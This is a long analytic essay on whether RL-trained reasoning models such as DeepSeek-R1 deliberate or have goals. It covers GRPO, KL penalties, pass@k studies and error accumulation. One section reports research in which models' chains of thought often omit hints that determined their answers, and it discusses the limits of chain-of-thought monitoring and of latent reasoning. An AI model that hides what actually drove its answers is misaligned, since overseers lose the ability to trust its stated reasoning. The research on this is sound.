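Suppose the model writes four answers, which receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and each of the others would have −0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare in the group. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal.

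The algorithm then changes the weights to increase

advantage × ln P(answer | question)

added up over the group. Next-token training also raises the probability of a whole text, so for an answer with an advantage of +1, the first adjustment is the one it would make if the answer were part of the training text. For an answer with −1, it is the same adjustment in reverse. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so if a solution takes a wrong turn, recovers and ends correctly, the wrong turn becomes more likely too.

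The algorithm keeps the changes small in two ways. It limits the credit for changing an answer's probability in one round, and it subtracts a penalty as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself.

DeepSeek first applied this method to a base model without giving it examples of good reasoning to imitate, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, so the model trained on more than five million of its own answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. It received one reward for a correct result, which a program checked against a stored answer or by running code on test cases. It received another for putting its reasoning and its final answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

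During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not asked it to do any of this.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, and then returned to ordinary training on existing text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that this text consisted of about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own earlier answers. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore still trained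 partly with teacher forcing, but the model itself had written much of the text it learned to predict.

### Which of Keshet's claims depend on how a model is trained?

Keshet writes that "sampling is not used during training", and that a model learns without generating text of its own or correcting itself over repeated attempts. This is true of pre-training but not of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by sampling answers and having them marked. He also says that the training objective doesn't encode truth conditions. But in mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches one that the developers took to be true.

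His account of reasoning models leaves this training out. He describes three methods from 2022 and 2023: prompting a model to write out its steps, sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. None of them changes the model's weights. His description of training would cover reasoning models if they were only ordinary language models used in these ways.

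Much of his argument still holds after the correction. His claim that randomness isn't authorship is just as plausible when the random draw happens during training. He can also still deny that a model owns its answers, because being rewarded for "102" doesn't by itself enable a model to stand by that answer.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the support for two of Keshet's claims. He infers from the next-token objective that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns, not from grasping meaning. That inference was already weak for text-only models, and for a reasoning model it also relies on an incomplete account of the training objective. In reply to compatibilists, he also argues that a model can't respond to reasons because statistical correlations govern its behaviour. But reinforcement learning strengthens correlations between ways of working on a problem and getting it right.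 Whether that amounts to responding to reasons depends partly on what the chain of thought does.

His best reply is already in his paper, which says that search methods choose among alternatives by "externally defined scoring procedures". A reward is such a procedure, applied during training instead of during use, so the standard that favors correct answers comes from outside the model. Barandiaran and Almendros would agree, since they count rewards among external norms.

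Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to revise more of their argument, because in GRPO there is no missing token for a model to intend to predict. They can still use the example of English*, which has the same statistics as English but different meanings. A program that compares the model's answer with a stored string would give the same rewards whatever the words meant. The English* argument works less well for programming, where the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs the code.

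### The case for continuity

There is a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning changes less than this suggests. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, studied training that balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the base model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(model, base)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. They were writing about rewards based on human preferences, but the mathematics holds for any reward. The best possible model under this objective gives each text x the probability

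P*(x) = P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where P₀ is the base model's probability, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats in a few lines, rewrites the objective as

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(model, P*)

The first term is the same for every model. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the model matches P*.

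Suppose a base model answers a question correctly with a probability of 0.1, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by e⁴, or 54.6, so their total weight is 5.46, while that of wrong answers is 0.9. The probability of a correct answer rises to 5.46 / 6.36, or about 0.86. If the model had two correct solutions, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, these would rise to 0.69 and 0.17, and the first would still be four times as likely as the second. The reward makes correct solutions more likely without changing their probabilities relative to each other.

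This is a precise version of Shanahan's suggestion that training with rewards is equivalent to adding more of the texts that raters like to the training data. In principle, developers could draw a huge number of texts from P* and train an ordinary next-token predictor on them. That predictor would write the same things as the model trained with rewards, equally often, so anyone who thinks only the finished model matters should treat the two models alike.

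Keshet could use this result to argue that a reasoning model is still a model of human text, adjusted to favour texts that score well. How much that concedes depends on β:

| Base probability of a correct answer | After training, β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.9996 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0.022 | 0.998 |

An answer that the base model almost never writes stays rare if the penalty for diverging from that model is heavy, but it can become the usual answer if the penalty is light. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the base model gives some probability to every possible text, including proofs that nobody has thought of. The claim that training only reweights the base model's texts therefore rules out no text unless the penalty is substantial.

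In practice, the penalty for moving away from the base model is often weak. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the model that the penalty refers to with the latest version, so the model could keep moving. DeepSeek also rescales rewards within each group, so the formula applies only roughly, but a weight that small would in theory multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. If such a model stays close to its base, the cause must be something else, such as the limited number of updates or the fact that the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model actually writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the result of Korbak and colleagues, similarly says that in practice explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping the training early.

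Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. They pointed out that without the penalty, a model can satisfy the objective by writing only the highest-scoring text, and that such training had often made models repetitive. Later training on checkable problems has partly weakened this argument, because developers now commonly drop the penalty and still get much better answers. But the worry about lost variety was well founded, and it is central to a dispute about what the training achieves.

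### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

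pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing many attempts (a high k) therefore shows what a model can do occasionally.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and no penalty, and tested it on 821 unseen competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
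|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was almost three times as likely as the base model to be right on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems when each had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tasks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

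A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so they read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six clear cases, five had at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

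They contrast this with distillation, in which a small model learns to predict the tokens of solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation did raise pass@k at every k. In this experiment, the new abilities came from next-token prediction rather than reinforcement learning, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning is what takes a model beyond prediction.

Other researchers disagree. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that presented evidence of behaviour the base model didn't show even under extensive sampling. One of them, ProRL, used much longer training, and the other used controlled tasks that combine simpler skills. The length of training could matter a great deal. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on about 460,000 sampled answers, less than a tenth of the number used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

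Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but argue that the total hides real gains. Standard training samples about eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. The extra training can only make the model's answers more alike, which leaves it unable to solve other problems.

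One study took the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times and followed them through training. Some became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Chance could account for part of this, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The study's second experiment is more informative. It updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, and the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

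In that experiment, the model had no correct answers to learn from and the updates only made its wrong answers less likely, yet it came to solve more problems. It therefore wasn't learning by imitating human text or its own correct answers. The gains were modest, however. The full method, which adds a few other updates, raised pass@256 from 80.9% to 81.1% on one hard benchmark, left it unchanged on another, and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of three problems.

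Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how better reliability on single steps could produce a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the rate for the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The researchers trained models only on one-step calculations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems of two to five steps. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

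They call the result a new capability, on the grounds that a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling lacks the ability. That depends on how many attempts count as exhaustive. With a 0.24% success rate per attempt, the untrained model has about a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts, the number they use as an example, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on some tests, so by their standard the untrained model probably already had the ability. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether a capability is new even if they agree on the measurements.

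Other work from 2026 mostly finds that reinforcement learning improves reliability, with some exceptions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. The trained models improved mostly by finishing within the token limit and by being right more often on problems that both models could solve. They rarely solved a problem that their starting models had failed in eight attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise describes ordinary training as making known solutions more reliable, and treats keeping rare solutions and discovering new ones as separate tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that pass@k, even with a large k, is only a proxy for what a base model can do.

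On balance, the training methods that researchers can study openly mainly make existing abilities reliable, and sometimes extend them. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that companies train for longer.

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, the change matters for goal-directed agency, which requires bringing an outcome about and not merely having it among the possible outputs. The base model's one correct answer in 256 attempts is useless unless something picks it out, and in these experiments a program with the stored answer did that. After training, the model gives the correct answer more often without such help, so part of the selection has moved from the program into the model's weights.

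### What changes inside the network

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also compares the internal states of models before, during and after reinforcement learning. It tracks features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected late-layer features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly, without reinforcement learning, recovered around 80% of the improvement. This fits the view that the base model already had most of what it needed.

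Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether reinforcement learning changes how a small model represents mistakes. They took 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved during its reinforcement learning, inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the network's activity. For the main type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no trend over training. Meanwhile, the model's first-attempt accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

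They say this proves that the knowledge was already there. That claim is too strong, because the earliest version they examined had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of the 128 tested. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so we would also expect little change in the network.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a different result. Most of the features that mattered for reasoning already existed in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 had scores near zero early in training and clearly positive ones by the end. The paper describes these as behaviours that training seems to build from scratch. An early low score could also mean that the feature existed but played no part in reasoning, so the evidence that training created wholly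 new features is only suggestive.

### Traces of next-token training

If reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities the base model already has, the effects of pre-training should remain visible. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the rule was the same. They argued that a system trained to predict text will do worse when the right answer is improbable text.

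In 2024 they repeated such tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it still did best when the task or the answer was likely, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Both models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the effect. The results do show that in 2024 reinforcement learning had weakened the influence of text statistics but had not removed it.

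DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model that had learned from several. The model was rewarded for correct answers but not for readable prose, so its training did not discourage the mixing, and its output drifted away from the way people write. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language and found that it made the model slightly less accurate.

Such traces are weak evidence against agency, since people also decode a familiar sentence more easily than a string of unrelated words, and a bilingual person may switch languages while working something out. The traces do count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning replaces a text predictor with something unrelated to it.

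### Images and speech

The algorithm needs only outputs sampled from the model, the probability of each one, and a reward, so it works the same way when the question includes a picture. Yue and colleagues examined a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, trained with GRPO on geometry problems with diagrams. As with text problems, the trained model solved more of the other visual mathematics problems on the first attempt, but fewer when given many attempts. *ReSI-Math* (2026) applies this training to three sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, using a single problem at a time. The gains were uneven, and training on one problem could make the model solve problems more or less reliably.

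*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) studies a small agent, in text and vision-language versions, that operates web pages rather than answering questions. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added nothing to what the agent had learned from examples. The paper explains that the agent already did better when it always took its most probable action than when it sampled, and GRPO can only improve on what the model samples. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns anything new, even when the model acts on something outside itself.

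The algorithm can also be applied to models that produce image or speech codes from a fixed vocabulary, because a sequence of codes has a probability just as a sentence does. It is harder to apply to flow matching, which gives no probability for the finished picture, so developers have to change the method first. Speech often has no correct answer to check, so developers may rely on judgements of which sample sounds better, as Alibaba did in preference training for the Talker in Qwen3-Omni.

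### Which features a reasoning model keeps

The table applies the seven features of a text-only model to two text models and to the vision-language model that Yue and colleagues examined.

| Feature | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Next-token objective | In pre-training only | In pre-training and some later stages | In earlier training only |
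| 3. Human-written training data | In pre-training; its own answers afterwards | In part; also its own selected answers | In part; also pictures and its own answers |
| 4. Discrete tokens | Yes | Yes | For text, not for pictures |
| 5. Sampling only in use | No | No | No |
| 6. Text-only input | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Fixed weights in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows why reinforcement learning only partly answers Shanahan's argument. He would be more willing to speak of belief in a system that checked its hypotheses and adjusted its weights. Something like this happens millions of times in training, but a separate program does the checking, usually by comparing the model's answer with a stored one instead of with the world. This learning stops once DeepSeek releases the model, so if one user points out a mistake, the next user may still get the same wrong answer.

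## Is a chain of thought deliberation?

Keshet denies that a reasoning model deliberates when it produces a chain of thought, though the text often reads like somebody thinking a problem through. He argues that a model may generate several explanations and settle on the most common one without understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing any of them. He considers this only "statistical selection".

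That is a fair description of self-consistency, in which a program outputs the most common of many answers. If 12 answers to 17 × 6 are "102" and 8 are "112", the program outputs "102" without comparing the calculations behind them. In one long chain of thought, however, both calculations can appear in the same text. The model computes each later token from everything before it, so it could compare the two.

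Keshet's example of deliberation is a person who considers competing reasons and does what she judges best. Suppose she prefers the train to the bus because it is faster, then remembers that the train drivers are on strike and takes the bus. She considered more than one option and changed her mind because of the strike, since she would otherwise have taken the train. She also understood the strike as a reason and regarded the decision as her own.

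Researchers can test whether a model compares options, revises earlier steps, and gives answers that depend on the considerations it has written down. Testing whether anything is a reason for the model, which is what Keshet stresses, is much harder.

### What intermediate tokens add to computation

A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of blocks (96 in GPT-3), however hard the question is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how writing intermediate tokens first changes what a transformer can compute.

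A ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and the cups in these positions are swapped in turn: 1 with 3, 3 with 4, 2 with 5, 4 with 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 4, stays at 4, and then moves to 2. This game is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each item. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of blocks. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed transformer can do this correctly for lists of every length. A model that writes "3, 4, 4, 2" has to apply only one swap at a time, because each token stores the ball's position for the next step. With a chain of 1,000 tokens, GPT-3 could perform up to 96,000 blocks of processing in sequence instead of 96.

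Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey this result and later ones in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The table summarises how a transformer's expressive power grows with the number of intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
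| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, among other things |
| Up to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps of that kind |

In the proof for the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer can't store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs by adding up the moves to find the machine's current position, finding the last time the machine was there, and reading what it wrote.

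These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. They also assume an idealised form of attention and, for some of the results, a slightly modified network. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the longest chains would probably be impractical to run.

Even so, the results affect Keshet's description of a model as a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs. The description is still correct for a model with a chain of thought, since

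P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. But given enough intermediate tokens, such a mapping can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can complete in a reasonable time. One such procedure lists the options, scores each against several considerations and picks the best. Calling the model a mapping therefore doesn't rule out that it weighs options. Nor does the added power come from chance, because the theory treats the model as deterministic, as under greedy decoding.

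### Do errors accumulate?

A longer chain also gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argued that this dooms any system that writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates the argument with an error rate of 1% per token, which leaves a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct and a 0.004% chance that 1,000 are. If LeCun were right, a chain of several thousand tokens would be nearly useless, and a model could never recover from a bad step the way the woman did when she remembered the strike.

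The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of error and, more importantly, that no error can be undone. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) proposes an alternative in which a model that goes off track has some chance of recovering at each step. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off, a 20% chance of returning. After 100 tokens, it has about a 95% chance of being on track, and this hardly changes as the text gets longer.

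*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects instead that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens. This helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. If a 100-token text had five key tokens, each with a 20% error rate, and no errors elsewhere, the chance of getting every token right would be only 33%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without a chain of thought, though, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without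 a mistake.

The error rate also rose as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula predicts. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models without a chain of thought had the same weakness. The researchers suggest that next-token training is responsible. In ordinary text, a list of sums full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake, so a model that predicts text well should make one too.

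Qwen3's reasoning models didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps didn't produce this effect, so the chain alone doesn't explain it. Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or it may have helped that the software removed their earlier chains of thought. The new chains didn't refer to the earlier answers, so the models were ignoring bad answers rather than identifying and correcting them.

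In another test, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model as V3, added over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80% of totals correct. At LeCun's illustrative error rate, and with only one token per number, GPT-5's chance of success would have been about three in ten billion. The real rate of uncorrected errors must have been around one in 10,000 steps or lower. The test checked only the total, so it can't show whether GPT-5 rarely made mistakes or often caught them.

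These results come from 2025 models doing a simple task, adding numbers, but they are enough to reject the claim that errors must ruin any long chain written token by token. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests a more limited claim, that a model corrects its errors successfully until a task passes some threshold of complexity, after which accuracy falls rapidly.

### Does the answer depend on the stated reasons?

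A chain of thought can improve accuracy without giving the real reasons for an answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and they test this by changing either the chain or the question.

Researchers cut the chain short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on that part of the chain. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the chain or may have corrected the mistake. Of these, only the correction would be evidence of deliberation.

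Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model would normally answer C, but switches to B when the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. If its chain gives a scientific argument for B without mentioning the professor, that argument can't be the full explanation. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

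Those models date from early 2025, so we can't assume their rates hold for current ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a prompt delivers such a cue. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically in its safety framework reports.

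Hint experiments are evidence against deliberation in the cases they cover. If the professor's opinion determined the answer, the model didn't reach it by weighing the scientific considerations in its chain. Similarly, we wouldn't say that someone weighed a candidate's qualifications if she chose him because he was her friend and praised his qualifications afterward. But the rates cover only questions where a hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often the reasons in an ordinary chain are the ones that produced the answer.

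### Experiments with meaningless chains

In *Position*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thoughts. They object that phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute" encourage people to assume the text works as it would for a person. Because pages of rambling English are hard to check for valid reasoning, they rely largely on experiments with chains that a program can check.

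In these experiments, researchers trained transformers to find routes through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps lists of the places it has examined and the places it has yet to examine. The models learned to write similar steps before giving a route. A program could then check whether the steps were valid and whether they led to the route. The steps and the route were only loosely related, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

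The researchers then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models were at least as accurate as those trained on the correct records. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than what the working means. Further training with GRPO made the models' routes more accurate, even for models trained on swapped records, whose working remained almost entirely invalid.

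They found something similar with existing language models from the Llama and Qwen families, which answered questions better when trained on wrong intermediate steps paired with right answers than when trained on correct steps. In a separate study, seeing a model's chain of thought or a summary of it made people more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A convincing chain is therefore poor evidence that the model thought carefully.

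The maze models' swapped records concerned other mazes, so they can't have been reasons for the models' routes. This shows that a model can learn to write useless working and still answer well, but not that every model's working is useless. The researchers had trained the maze models to write those records, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed its long chains while it was being rewarded for correct answers, so its chains may be more useful.

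The addition task gives a better idea of when a chain matters. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without intermediate tokens, while R1 could add over 100 with them. R1's chain very probably carried subtotals on which the answer depended, since a record of some other sum would hardly have helped, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test this by altering the subtotals. The more sequential steps a problem needs beyond what the network can do in one pass, the more the chain has to carry information the answer depends on, though not necessarily in a form people can read.

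Kambhampati and colleagues argue that users can't rely on a model's intermediate tokens to decide whether its answer is right. They don't deny that these tokens help the model, or that some passages may correspond to reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that intermediate tokens can have an interpretable meaning but don't have to. These arguments are a strong objection to treating every chain of thought as a record of deliberation, but they don't support Keshet's claim that no chain involves deliberation.

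### A society of thought

If a model weighs considerations, we might expect its chains of thought to contain objections and replies. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for such exchanges in chains written for 8,262 problems. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary chatbot built from the same base model. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark where each chain contained a question and its answer, a shift in perspective, a conflict between perspectives, or a reconciliation of them.

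After adjusting for length, Kim and colleagues found that R1's chains of thought were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions and answers, 21 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger, at 46, 38 and 34 points. R1 also showed these behaviors more often on harder problems.

Asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire," R1 suggested adding "deep-seated" in its chain of thought, then wrote that this idea "wasn't in the original". It also chose "hurled" over "cast", which can be less forceful than "flung". On a chemistry problem, it broke off partway through to note that a compound was cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene. V3's solution to the same problem contained no such checks and was wrong.

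Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought". They take no position on whether the text simulates a group of people or one mind imagining a discussion, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*. Kambhampati and colleagues object that such studies don't directly connect the text of the chain to the final answer, and that a model trained on human writing may simply imitate how people sound when they reason.

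Kim and colleagues tried to establish a causal connection. In a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, they found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!" They strengthened this feature while the model played a number game, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where a correct answer would be (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The results over 1,024 problems were as follows.

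| Change to the feature | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work, backtrack and set subgoals more often. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of finished chains, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its accuracy doubled. Strengthening randomly chosen features associated with conversation helped much less.

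The experiment still doesn't show that arguments in the text caused the improvement. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy came through increases in checking, subgoals and similar behaviour. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model's usual amount of self-questioning may have contributed little. Researchers could settle the matter by editing an individual objection. If the original sentence had mentioned deep-seated hatred, R1's objection to the phrase would no longer apply, and a model that weighed the objection should be more willing to keep the phrase.

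Reinforcement learning can encourage this style without directly rewarding it. The Decoder reports that base models began to produce more self-questioning text when Kim and colleagues rewarded them for accuracy. In these experiments, at least, writing out a discussion also helped the models learn to find correct answers. A small Qwen model first trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28% for one first trained on monologues.

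### Reasoning without written tokens

A model can use intermediate steps without writing words. Developers can feed the network's final list of numbers straight back into the network, instead of turning it into a token, and repeat this several times before the model writes anything. Researchers call this latent thought, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares it mathematically with a written chain. Kambhampati and colleagues cite early evidence that such methods can improve accuracy further.

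A token from GPT-3's vocabulary can convey at most about 16 bits of information, because there are only 50,257 possible tokens. The list of 12,288 numbers inside the network can convey far more. A model that passes such lists forward doesn't have to pick one word at each step, and might keep several possible solutions open.

Keshet describes the intermediate steps of reasoning models as token sequences produced from learned patterns. That description doesn't fit latent steps, which aren't tokens and which the software doesn't sample. He could easily refer to learned patterns in vectors instead, but the change would show that neither tokens nor sampling can explain why a reasoning model fails to deliberate, if it does fail. A latent chain also contains no objections or second thoughts to read, so people who think the model does deliberate would have to find the weighing in the network's internal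 activity.

### Responding to reasons and recognising them

The evidence supports calling a chain of thought deliberation in a functional sense. On some problems, reasoning models generate alternatives, reject some of them, and reach answers that very probably depend on intermediate results. "Statistical selection" is a poor description of this process, which can carry a subtotal through a hundred additions. But the models deliberate unreliably, and the reasons in their chains are sometimes not the ones that determined the answer.

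This also weakens Keshet's claim that models fail the compatibilists' test of responding to reasons. If changing a relevant fact reliably changes a model's answer in the appropriate way, the model responds to that fact. The hint experiments show that it may also respond to irrelevant facts, but people do too.

However, functional deliberation doesn't require much. A chess program examines thousands of continuations and discards those that lose its queen, but few people would say that it recognises the loss of a queen as a reason. Keshet can therefore accept all the evidence about how chains work and still deny that a model recognises reasons as reasons. He thinks that would require states with meaning for the model itself, so his denial rests on his argument about intrinsic intentionality. If that argument succeeds, even a perfectly faithful chain wouldn't be deliberation in his sense. His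 claims about token sequences and statistical selection aren't enough on their own to show that a reasoning model can't deliberate.

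## Do reasoning models have goals of their own, and do they own their actions?

A chain of thought can compare options without anyone wanting the result. A detective in a novel weighs the evidence because she wants to catch the murderer, but that goal belongs to the character, and the novelist may only want to finish the chapter. Several researchers think a language model can write characters with goals but has none of its own, not even to finish the text. They were mostly considering models trained to predict text, so their view is most likely to be wrong about models trained with rewards.

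### Predictors that simulate agents

People who write on the internet disagree, so a model with one consistent set of beliefs couldn't predict all of their text well. But most documents come from an author with a fairly coherent outlook. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model sometimes infers roughly what the author of a text believes, wants and intends, and uses this to predict what comes next.

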